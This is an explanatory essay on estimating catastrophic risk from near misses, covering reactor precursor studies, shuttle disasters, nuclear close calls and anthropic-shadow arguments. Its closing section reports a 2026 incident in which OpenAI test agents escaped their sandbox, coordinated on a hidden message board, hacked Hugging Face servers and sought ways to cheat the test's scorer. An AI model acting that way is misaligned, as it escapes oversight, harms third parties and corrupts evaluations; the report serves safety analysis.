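*Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982) was the first American study of this kind and covered 1969 to 1979. From about 19,400 event reports, the analysts picked 529 for detailed review and identified 169 precursors. They estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. Sattison gives the figure as 2.3. At that rate, a hundred reactors would have a case of severe core damage about every four years.

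The nuclear industry objected. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983) reviewed the criticisms in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, although their employer, Science Applications, had done much of the original study. The most detailed came from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, which rescored the 52 most serious precursors and gave nearly all of them lower probabilities.

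The widest gap among the best-known events was over the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. In March 1975, an engineer there was using a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the cables. The fire disabled all the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor, and operators cooled it with pumps meant for other purposes. Minarick and Kukielka scored the event at 0.39. INPO put it below 0.004. Much of the difference comes from three judgements:

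| Failure | Minarick and Kukielka | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| High-pressure water injection is lost | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Operators cannot lower the reactor's pressure | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Low-pressure water injection is lost | 0.1 | 0.01 |

In a simplified model, the core is damaged if high-pressure injection is lost and either of the other two failures follows. The probability of core damage is then 0.33 using the first column and 0.0035 using the second. Both groups agreed about what had burned and used similar event trees, but they disagreed about how likely the operators were to restore the failed systems, and the record of the fire could not settle that disagreement.

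A second dispute was over how to count Three Mile Island. Minarick and Kukielka included it as a precursor with a probability of 1 because its core had been damaged. One accident in the study's 432 reactor-years is 2.3 per 1,000, about half of even the highest estimate. Basin and colleagues point out that one could instead treat only the first part of the accident as given and assign probabilities to the failures that followed. That would lower the estimate, but it would also treat an accident that happened as unlikely.

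Adding up near misses can also count the same danger twice. Suppose a reactor accident requires both a power cut and a broken generator. If a reactor has a power cut once in ten years and its generator is broken 1% of the time, the true accident rate is 0.001 a year. Over 500 reactor-years there would be about 50 power cuts, each with a 1% chance of causing an accident, which gives a rate of 0.001 a year. Inspectors would also find that generators had been broken for about five reactor-years in total, and the chance of a power cut during that time adds another 0.001. The sum is twice the true rate because it counts each possible accident once as a power cut and again as a broken generator.

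Near misses are hard to interpret statistically because an event that the safeguards stopped is evidence about both the safeguards and the danger, as Bier and Mosleh noted in *The Analysis of Accident Precursors and Near Misses* (1990). An estimate should account for both. Statisticians have since proposed several ways of estimating accident rates from precursors, and Bier and Yi compared some of them in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies* (1995), using simulated data for which the true rate is known.

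Basin and colleagues concluded that the scores were good enough to rank events but were not accurate probabilities. That seems right for Browns Ferry, which came second on both lists of probabilities, excluding one event that INPO rated unusually high. A ranking is useful for deciding what a plant should repair first, but much less useful for judging whether the overall risk is acceptable.

### What happened afterwards

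At 2.3 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, a hundred reactors would have about nine severe accidents in forty years, but American power reactors have had none since Three Mile Island. Either the first estimate was too high or the reactors became safer.

There is good evidence that the reactors became safer. Owners changed equipment and procedures after many of the precursors, so Basin and colleagues warned against using the estimate to predict the future. Analysts found 58 precursors from 1980 and 1981, so the events had not become rarer, but most were less serious. The estimated rate of severe core damage fell to 1.6 per 10,000 reactor-years, partly because the data no longer included Three Mile Island. The NRC's list of significant precursors has 40 events from the 1970s, 12 from the 1980s, three from the 1990s and one since, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002.

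The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because the method kept changing. Sattison considers it inappropriate to infer an overall trend from the programme's reports. The NRC sees a large improvement, but acknowledges that its simpler calculations before 1992 may have overstated some risks and that its early screening rules missed some precursors.

The number of precursors is also a poor guide to the total risk. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counted 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the lowest ten-year total on record. Two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the risk. An industry that eliminated only minor near misses could halve its count and hardly become safer.

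A near miss can show how a later accident could begin, as an event at Davis-Besse did in September 1977. A pressure relief valve stuck open while the reactor was running at low power, and operators found the problem and closed off the leak. The event has a score of one in a thousand on the NRC's list of precursors. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators did not realise it for more than two hours. They had not been told what the Davis-Besse event had shown.

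### A model with two unknowns

The yearly risk of a disaster can be split into two parts:

risk = rate of dangerous events × chance that the safeguards fail

A near miss suggests that dangerous events are more common than previously thought, but it is also a test that the safeguards passed. How these two effects combine depends on how uncertain the frequency of dangerous events and the reliability of the safeguards were beforehand.

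Suppose somebody knows very little about how often dangerous events occur or how likely the safeguards are to fail. Their best guess for the rate is 0.1 events a year, with about as much confidence as if they had seen one event in ten years. (Statisticians express this uncertainty as a Gamma distribution.) They consider every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible, so the average is 0.5. Their estimate of the risk of catastrophe is therefore 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05 a year.

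After T more years with k dangerous events, all of them stopped, Bayes' rule gives these new averages:

rate = (1 + k) / (10 + T)

chance of failure = 1 / (2 + k)

If ten years pass with three near misses, the estimated rate of dangerous events doubles to 4/20, or 0.2, and the estimated chance that the safeguards fail falls to 1/5, also 0.2. The risk is the product of the two, 0.04. If ten years pass with no dangerous events, the rate falls to 1/20, or 0.05, but the chance of failure stays at 0.5 because nothing has tested the safeguards. The risk is then 0.025.

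So the estimated risk is higher after near misses than after quiet years, but it can still be lower than it was at the start. In this example, no number of near misses in ten years could raise the risk above the original 0.05. With thirty near misses, the rate would rise to 1.55 a year and the chance of failure would drop to 1/32, for a risk of 0.048.

That result depends on being equally in the dark about both parts. Someone who already knew that the safeguards fail half the time would learn nothing about them from a near miss, and someone who already knew the rate would learn only about the safeguards:

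| What is uncertain | Risk at the start | After ten quiet years | After ten years with three near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 5% | 2.5% | 4% |
| Only the rate of dangerous events | 5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Only the safeguards | 5% | 5% | 2% |

Three near misses double the estimated risk in the second row but cut it by more than half in the third, where they lower it more than a period without near misses would. Two people who disagree about whether a near miss is alarming may both be reasoning correctly if one initially thought the danger was rare and the other initially doubted the safeguards.

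The model does not include how near each miss was. An event that broke one barrier out of four counts the same as one that broke three, although the second is much more worrying. Precursor scores can measure this for reactors because engineers know roughly how often each remaining barrier fails. The model also gives every event the same chance of getting past the safeguards. If later events are harder to stop, as they may be with more capable AI agents, earlier successes are weaker evidence that the safeguards will keep working.

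### Why people treat near misses as successes

People often draw a more comforting conclusion from a near miss than the evidence supports. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and people working in the space industry judged the manager of an invented spacecraft project. Under time pressure, the manager had skipped checks that might have revealed a design flaw. In one version the mission succeeded without trouble, in another the flaw caused a problem but the spacecraft survived by luck, and in a third the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free mission, and much lower after the loss.

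Participants' ratings of the manager varied between versions, though there is a case for giving the same rating each time because the manager had made the same decisions. They blamed the manager when the flaw destroyed the spacecraft and hardly seemed to notice the flaw when luck prevented the damage.

In a second experiment, Dillon and Tinsley told participants the probability that bad weather would damage a Mars rover and asked them whether to drive through it. Participants who knew that earlier drives in such weather had ended safely were more willing to take the risk. Dillon and Tinsley argued that the earlier escapes made the same probability feel less dangerous. If participants had not been told the probability, their greater willingness could have been a sensible use of evidence, since stopped events can also lower an estimate under the two-part model.

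The same near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they see it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, distinguished between near misses that people see as disasters that did not occur and those they see as disasters that almost did. In their experiments about hurricanes, people whose house had come through earlier storms unharmed were less interested in protecting it. They became more cautious if the description included a sign of how easily the harm could have happened, such as serious damage next door.

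These experiments measured choices in imagined situations, where mistakes have no consequences, and they do not show how large the effect is among professionals with time to investigate. Sandman, in *Interpreting near misses*, argues that safety professionals tend to take near misses more seriously than everyone else does. He also describes a bias in the other direction, in which people search for earlier warnings after every serious accident and can easily forget how many similar events were not followed by one.

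### Challenger and Columbia

NASA lost two space shuttles, each after a series of near misses that it had come to accept. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Each time a fault causes no harm, people become more willing to treat it as normal, until a condition that would once have stopped a launch no longer does.

Challenger broke apart in January 1986, on the shuttle's 25th flight, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber rings were supposed to seal the joints, but gas had damaged them on several earlier flights. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring by a third of its radius, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission investigating the accident, objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. He saw the damage as a sign that NASA did not understand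 the joint, and argued that NASA could not use it to work out how much margin was left.

Feynman also found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The earlier flights were weak evidence for choosing between these estimates, because even if each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, the probability of 24 safe flights in a row was 79%.

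The damaged rings were much more informative, but only when they were compared with the undamaged ones. On the evening before the launch, engineers worried that the cold would stiffen the rings, and the discussion focused on the flights with damage. Those flights had taken place on both warm and cold days, so the link between cold and damage was easy to miss. The commission later added the flights without damage. All four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F (19°C) or above. The temperature at Challenger's launch was close to freezing.

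The space shuttle Columbia disintegrated on re-entry in February 2003 because a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and broken a hole in the left wing. Foam had come off on more than 80% of the earlier missions for which investigators had usable pictures. In October 2002, a piece from the same part of the tank had struck one of the boosters, and NASA had decided that it could keep flying while it investigated.

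NASA was right that most foam strikes were harmless. If foam came off on about 90 of the 112 earlier flights and never destroyed a shuttle, the formula above puts the chance of disaster at 1/92 for each such flight. NASA's mistake was to treat that risk as negligible. A risk of about 1% is very high for a vehicle carrying seven people, and a hundred safe flights are too few to show that the risk is much smaller.

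More detailed methods were available by then. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck had used the first 33 flights to model how damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles could cause an accident, as described in the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). NASA later developed its own precursor analysis. *Development of NASA's Accident Precursor Analysis Process*, by Maggio, Groen and colleagues, presents it as a link between risk models, which often use general failure statistics, and the anomalies that engineers find in a particular system. Foam strikes were such an anomaly, and a model built from the expected failures of known parts would have left them out until somebody asked what damage a larger piece could do.

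### How close have nuclear weapons come to being used?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and scholars disagree about how much of that record is due to luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared two theories of dangerous technology. The optimistic theory is that well-run organisations can prevent accidents through training, backup systems and learning from mistakes. The pessimistic theory is that serious accidents will eventually happen in complicated systems whose parts affect each other quickly. Sagan at first had some sympathy for the optimistic theory, but he found so many close calls in the American record that he judged the pessimistic one the better guide.

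One of Sagan's cases comes from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned this into the signal for pilots to take off in nuclear-armed fighters. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them. The case interested Sagan because the danger came from the safety system itself, since without the alarm there would have been no order to take off.

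Two decades later, a report from Chatham House, a British policy institute, reached a similar conclusion. *Too Close for Comfort* (2014) describes 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002, and stresses how often the outcome depended on one person's judgement. In 1983, for example, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm and told his superiors so. Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the report, has argued in later work that scholars and officials underestimate the role of luck. People who assume that a past crisis ended well because somebody was in control will expect to control the next one too.

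In *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017), Bruno Tertrais reviewed 37 crises and technical incidents since 1945 and concluded that the world had rarely, if ever, been as close to nuclear war as people claim. Leaders were cautious, and false warnings had to pass several checks before anyone could act on them. He thinks this caution and these working safeguards are enough to explain why none of the events led to nuclear war, without appealing to luck.

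Both sides can cite the same incidents. In November 1979, computers at the North American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet attack because somebody had loaded a training exercise into the live system. Officers checked the warning against data from radars and satellites, which showed no missiles, and the alarm ended within minutes. Tertrais sees this as a safeguard working as it should, while Sagan sees a failure that nobody had foreseen. The repairs did not prevent a faulty computer chip from causing further false warnings in June 1980.

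The disagreement is mostly about what would have happened next. If Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors could still have doubted it, and the Soviet leadership would still have had to order a launch. An engineer would want a failure probability for each of those steps. For a generator, hundreds of tests provide that figure, but nobody has comparable data on leaders who believe missiles are on their way. The precursor method therefore works only for the early part of the sequence, where there are enough computer and radar failures to count.

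Agreeing on how many near misses to include doesn't help much either. With the same starting assumptions as before and seventy years without nuclear use, the two-part model gives a yearly risk of 0.6% if there were no near misses, 1.2% if there were 13, and still 1.2% if there were 37. The extra near misses raise the rate of dangerous events, but they also count as further tests that the safeguards passed. These figures are only illustrative because the starting assumptions are invented, but they show that a longer list of near misses is weak evidence for a much higher risk unless there is separate evidence of how close each one came to nuclear use.

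The 2025 forum post *Catastrophes in high risk years become less likely* argues strongly that a long list of near misses should make people doubt that the misses were near. A record of 20 years with a near miss and no catastrophe would be about 375,000 times as likely with a 5% chance of catastrophe in each of those years as with a 50% chance.

This calculation works well against the idea that each incident had an even chance of causing nuclear war, but it is much less useful for choosing between smaller probabilities. The same record is only 2.3 times as likely under a 1% chance as under a 5% chance, yet those two figures would lead to very different policies. The calculation also assumes that someone would have been alive to write the post if one of those years had ended in full-scale nuclear war.

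### Can anyone trust a very small number?

Managers at NASA had an argument for their figure of 1 in 100,000, and the argument was bad. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out how to allow for that possibility. When experts calculate the chance of a catastrophe, they really calculate the chance on the assumption that their argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument, the full probability is

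P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument convincing and gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. If it does contain one, the reader thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the two gives one in a million, so the reader's estimate should be about a thousand times the report's, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

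A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Many flawed papers escape retraction, so the true rate of serious error should be higher. Studies suggest that hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though a mistake can kill someone.

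Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three groups. The underlying theory may be inadequate, the model may apply the theory badly, or someone may make a mistake in the calculation. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. With the shuttle's rubber rings, the flaw was in the model. NASA had a figure for how deep the erosion went but did not understand what controlled it.

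The correction matters only when the calculated risk is tiny. It might change a 10% risk to 10.001%, which is a negligible difference. When the calculated risk is tiny, the correction nearly always raises it, because if an argument for a one-in-a-billion risk is wrong, almost any other number will be higher.

The method's weak point is that it needs the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which no calculation provides. A pessimist could choose a figure large enough to make any project look reckless. If a reader put that chance at only one in a million, the total in the example would fall from one in a million to about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that accurate values are unlikely to be available, but even a rough figure can show that the published number is too precise to rely on.

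For the shuttle, a rough figure would have been enough. Suppose an official in 1985 was 99% sure of the managers' argument and would otherwise have accepted the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. The combined risk is about 1 in 9,100 for each flight, eleven times the managers' figure. The 1% chance that the managers were wrong accounts for 91% of that risk. The damaged rings should then have made the official much less sure of the managers' argument.

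A second argument can reduce the remaining doubt if it does not share the weaknesses of the first. Near misses can provide one because they happen in the real system, not in a model of it. Early in the shuttle programme, the formal risk model included only a small fraction of the risk that later flights revealed, and engineers discovered much of the rest from things that went wrong without destroying the vehicle. However, analysts still use models to score near misses. If there is a 1% chance that a reactor model omits something important, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage when it does, the risk from an event scored at one in a million is about eleven times as high as its score. The same correction would hardly change a score of 1 in 100.

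## Does our own survival distort the record?

When we estimate risk by counting quiet years or scoring near misses, we assume that someone would have survived to record a catastrophe. That assumption fails if the catastrophe kills everyone. If an asteroid had wiped out humanity a century ago, no geologist would be here to find the crater. People will therefore always look back on a past without human extinction, whether extinction is very unlikely or they have been very lucky.

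Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that this selection effect makes history a biased guide to the worst natural risks. They call the events that we could not find in our own past the "anthropic shadow", where "anthropic" refers to the existence of observers. The impact of a 100 km wide asteroid in the last million years would fall in the shadow. We know that no such impact occurred, but they argue that this doesn't show such impacts to be extremely improbable.

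Their simplest model has two quantities. P is the chance that a catastrophe, such as an enormous volcanic eruption, happens in some period, and Q is the chance that humanity survives it. The probability that people who exist afterwards have the catastrophe in their past is

P(catastrophe | people exist) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose the eruption has a probability P = 0.5 of happening on a planet, and people have a probability Q = 0.1 of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets, 500 have the eruption, and people survive on 50 of those. People also live on the 500 planets with no eruption. Of the 550 inhabited planets, 50 have an eruption in their past, which is one in eleven. The true chance is one in two, or 5.5 times as high. As Q approaches zero, the ratio of the true chance to the observed frequency grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that history should give us no confidence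 about events that nobody could survive.

In 1983, Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays had struck the Earth and Moon for 4.5 billion years, at higher energies than any collider could reach, without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues replied that we could not have found ourselves on a destroyed Earth, so its survival proves little.

The bias could also run the other way. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, noted that humans might never have evolved if the asteroid that struck 65 million years ago had been much smaller. Our past may therefore contain a larger number of moderate catastrophes than is typical for a planet like ours.

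### One century survived

Suppose the chance that everyone dies is either 50% a century or 1% a century, and you give these two views even odds. A century passes and people are still alive. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of surviving:

- High hazard: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
- Low hazard: 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495

The probability of the high hazard falls to 0.25/0.745, or about 34%. Someone who believes in the anthropic shadow may object that survival was the only thing anyone could have observed. On that view, observing survival had a probability of 1 under either hazard, so the probability of the high hazard stays at 50%.

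The gap widens with time. After ten centuries of survival, ordinary updating puts the probability of the high hazard at about 0.1% and the risk for the next century at just over 1%. The other method still gives 50% and 25.5%.

Both sides can agree that survival is certain if someone is there to observe it, but they disagree about which starting odds to combine with that certainty. Even odds were right for someone who did not yet know whether humanity would last the century. Anyone who treats survival as already known should instead start from odds of 34 to 66, which already take it into account. Staying at 50% requires the further premise that your own existence is no evidence about the hazard.

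### Why the bias may cancel out

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the formula but denies that it shows a bias in our estimates. The formula takes a known hazard and gives the record that survivors should expect. We have to infer the hazard from the record, and then the fact that anyone survived is also evidence.

Suppose people have survived eleven periods with one eruption, and know that 90% of eruptions are fatal. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption per period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Given that they survived, a record with exactly one eruption is 3.9 times as probable at the higher rate, and this effect is the shadow. But surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times as probable at the lower rate. Together, the two effects favour the lower rate by 72 to 1, the same ratio as one head in eleven tosses of a coin would give. Thomas argues that believers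 in the shadow count only the first effect.

The intuition behind the shadow often comes from a fishing analogy. If a net has six-inch holes, you can't infer from a catch of only large fish how many small ones are in the pond. Thomas points out that this depends on why the net has large holes. If someone designed it to catch every fish, the large holes are evidence that there are no small fish. Our existence is like the second net, because a dangerous planet is less likely to have anyone on it.

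He also imagines Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth's history but whose life never depended on it. Jill can treat the Earth's long survival as evidence of low risk. Jack, on Earth, knows everything she does about eruptions and about who exists on each planet. The only difference is that each knows which of the two they are. Thomas sees no reason for this to change anyone's estimate of how often volcanoes erupt.

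Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, reached much the same conclusion earlier in a forum post, and tested the opposing view with a hypothetical gamble. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and another fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, point it at your head, pull the trigger and survive. If you can learn nothing from having survived, you should not mind switching guns for a second round. But a player who always switches has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving both rounds, because they are certain to face the dangerous gun once, while a player who keeps the same gun has about a 50% chance. Jonas Moss, who had defended the opposing view in the comments, conceded that it was incoherent to take survival for granted when learning about a risk but not when deciding whether to take it again.

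### Which rules bring the shadow back?

The answer can also depend on how people should reason about their own place among all observers. Philosophers have proposed two main rules. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who might have existed, which makes worlds with more observers more probable.

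The doomsday argument shows how SSA and SIA differ. Suppose there will be a total of either a billion humans or a trillion, at even odds, and you learn that you are among the first billion. Under SSA, your place in the birth order is a thousand times as probable if the total is a billion, so humanity will probably end soon. Under SIA, the larger total starts out a thousand times as probable because it includes a thousand times as many people, and the two effects cancel. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) confirms that SIA leaves the original odds unchanged.

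Taylor (2023), in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, applied both rules to the Cold War. She supposed that it had either a 99% or a 10% chance of causing extinction and that, if humanity survived, as many people would live after it as before it. Under either rule, someone alive afterwards should favour the lower risk by 90 to 1.

The table applies the rules to the example of surviving one century, assuming that the same number of people live in each century until extinction and that you live in the second.

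| Rule | Situation | Probability of the 50% hazard |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | Any of those below | 34% |
| SSA, counting everyone who ever lives | One planet, with at most two centuries of history | 34% |
| SSA, counting everyone who ever lives | One planet, with at most three centuries of history | 39% |
| SSA, counting only people in the second century | Very many planets with the same hazard | 50% |
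| Taking your existence for granted | Any | 50% |

The 39% comes from the doomsday argument, since you are more likely to be in the second century if there is no third. The fourth row shows a real anthropic shadow. With enough planets, somebody reaches the second century whatever the hazard, so if you count yourself only among those people, you learn nothing about the hazard from having reached it.

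Crisford objects that this grouping is arbitrary. To apply it to the real world, we would have to decide which aliens live at the "same" point in history as us. We could choose those living 4.5 billion years after their planet formed, or those living 100,000 years after their species learned to speak. Bostrom himself has argued that a respectable conclusion of this kind should not depend heavily on such a choice.

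Thomas relies on neither rule. He holds that in normal situations people should match their beliefs to known chances, though he expects some philosophers to dispute this. The anthropic shadow still has defenders, including Turchin (2022), who argues in *A Pin and a Balloon* that a catastrophe could be long overdue and that a surprisingly small human action could set it off. Even so, he thinks the Earth will probably stay habitable for millions of years.

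### Two attempts to avoid the problem

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) thought our survival could not even rule out that a typical region of space loses all its life every 10,000 years. They therefore looked for evidence that the selection effect could not distort. For many dangers, we can find such evidence beyond Earth. For example, no planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole, and many stars are very old.

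Vacuum decay is harder to study. In this hypothetical event, space itself would change to a lower-energy state, and the change would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming. Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age instead. If vacuum decay were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before it reached them. If it happened once per billion years on average, a region would be 55 times as likely to be intact 5 billion years after the Big Bang as after 9 billion. The Earth formed late, after about 9.1 billion years. From this and a model of when habitable planets form, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that such events happen less than about once per billion years. Natural particle collisions should trigger any such disaster at least a thousand times as often as colliders do, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the yearly risk from colliders below one in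 a trillion.

A reply from December 2005, *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, objected that most catastrophes do not work like this. Hostile robots spreading through space, one of the dangers Tegmark and Bostrom listed, would be more likely to seize existing planets than to wait aeons for new ones. If a danger begins only once a planet exists, planets that formed early have no advantage, so the Earth's formation date is no evidence of how likely that danger is. The objection does not apply to vacuum decay, which would also stop new planets from forming.

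Thomas thinks the method discards good evidence. At 95% confidence, the method shows that vacuum decay happens at most once per 2.5 billion years on average. Simply counting the 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay gives a stricter limit of once per 4.5 billion years.

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used the length of human history to limit how high the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes could plausibly be. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly extinction rate is μ, the chance of surviving that long is e^(−200,000μ), which is one in ten when μ is 1 in 87,000 and one in a million when μ is 1 in 14,000. They concluded that the natural risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 per year and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000.

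They then tested whether a selection effect could have misled them. If humans need a long time to develop science, any scientist will find a long human past. But if the hazard were high, most of the few species that developed science would have done so unusually fast. Suppose science could arise at any time but takes a million years on average, while extinction comes after 1,000 years on average. A typical scientist would then look back on only about 1,000 years. A 200,000-year past is therefore still strong evidence against a high hazard, and in this model the selection effect changes the limits on the hazard by less than a factor of two.

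The limits fail only if science almost never arises early. In the extreme case, it always takes exactly 200,000 years, and we can infer nothing about the hazard from a past of that length. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because modern behaviour such as making art appeared more than 100,000 years earlier in some parts of Africa than in Europe. Thomas thinks that even the extreme case is not a problem, because if humans had to survive for 200,000 years before doing science, the fact that we have done it is evidence that the hazard is low.

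Other species provide a separate check, since their extinction would not have prevented us from existing. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and typical extinction rates for mammals are well below the upper limits estimated for humans. None of this evidence covers dangers that early humans did not face, such as nuclear weapons.

### Do near misses escape the effect?

Survivors can count near misses, but the selection effect can still hide how likely those events were to kill everyone. On one hypothetical planet, a disaster happens in half of all periods and kills everyone nine times out of ten. On a second, a disaster happens in one period in eleven and never kills everyone. Survivors on either planet should expect about one near miss in eleven periods, yet the chance of extinction in the next period is 45% on the first and zero on the second.

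People could tell from that count which planet they were on only if they treated their own survival as evidence instead of taking it for granted. Their survival would then favor the second planet, where lasting eleven periods is about 700 times as probable.

Ćirković and colleagues' more general model supports the second approach. It gives N opportunities for a disaster, each with probability α, and a probability β that a disaster kills everyone. If every value of α and β is equally plausible at first, then after k survived disasters the probability of each pair is proportional to

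α^k × (1 − α)^(N−k) × (1 − β)^k

The part containing α is the same as for coin tosses, so this model estimates the frequency of disasters without bias. The average value of β is 1/(k + 2), as in the earlier two-part model, so many near misses again suggest that disasters are common but rarely fatal.

That conclusion is less reassuring when a catastrophe requires several failures at once. A commenter on *Anthropically blind*, a forum post that argues against the anthropic shadow, imagined coins that kill you only if they all land on 1. If there are two coins, and you have seen each land on 1 but never both together, you may have to accept a one-in-four chance of dying on the next toss. The reply was that you would reason in the same way if the coins released a diamond instead of killing you, so the danger is real but isn't due to the selection effect.

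*Nuclear fine tuning* applies the shadow to the nuclear close calls and argues that a long list of them makes a global catastrophe more credible. On this view, there are many worlds and most people live in those where war did not happen, so we find ourselves after a run of lucky escapes. A commenter in *Nuclear war anthropics* suggests a simpler explanation, that each incident was less likely to cause war than people had guessed.

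The same discussion raises a second difficulty, that many people might survive a nuclear war. Suppose war had broken out in nine of ten worlds like ours and left a fifth of the people alive each time. About 64% of the people now alive across all ten worlds would be living after a war. If war had broken out in only one of the ten, the figure would be about 2%. Even someone who counts only people alive today should therefore take the absence of a nuclear war in our world as evidence for the lower risk, by 2.7 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 under ordinary updating.

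## Were the AI incidents of 2026 warning shots?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot", and so do some of the company's harshest critics, but they don't all mean the same thing by the term.

### Two meanings of the term

"Warning shot" can mean a small event that is strong evidence of a larger danger, or an event that changes people's minds in time for them to act. The likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence is, and it is the same whether or not anyone pays attention. Whether an event changes minds depends on the audience, and a frightening event can change many minds even if it is poor evidence.

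In his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought people might not manage a serious response to dangerous AI systems until they had a clear warning shot. He added that if they were good at stopping small failures, they might never get a medium-sized one. Later discussion on AI safety forums was partly about whether a warning shot would change anything. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a 2022 post that warning shots probably wouldn't make much difference.

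The early signs at OpenAI fit one meaning of "warning shot" but not the other. In the weeks before the attack, staff saw several signs that were strong evidence of what was coming, but they kept the tests running.

### What happened at OpenAI

In May 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. In many training tasks, the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. On 12 May, an agent left a message for other agents, and on 26 May one reached the internet. An internal team noticed both behaviours late that month, but the leaders who handled the security response in July did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance.

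On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Staff traced it to agents using the message board and decided the test could continue. A week later, the agents' activity crashed an internal server. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which happened to delete the messages, and resumed testing. By 8 July, the agents had a new message board.

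The test was a set of 898 difficult cybersecurity problems. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and 93% of the problems agents discussed on the board came from that group. To find out what the models could do, OpenAI ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have. It also ran them without the monitors it used on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents.

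OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each on its own. About 1,200 of them found the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code.

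Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them fool the test's scorer. OpenAI first said that they wanted the answers to the test, but within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every problem, according to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They then read about the test online and came to believe that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

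Early on 12 July, most of the agents stopped at the same moment. Nobody knows why, according to *'Warning shots' for AI*, an account by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day and announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Other agents later gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's systems, which set off an alert on 19 July, eleven days after the second message board appeared and nearly ten weeks after the first message. OpenAI made the connection to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and announced it the next day.

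This incident is less reassuring than most near misses. In the two-part model of dangerous events and safeguards, an event that safeguards stop is also evidence that they work. In this case, OpenAI's containment failed, its staff dismissed one alert, and most of the attackers stopped for unknown reasons. Only Hugging Face's eviction of the remaining agents counts as a successful safeguard.

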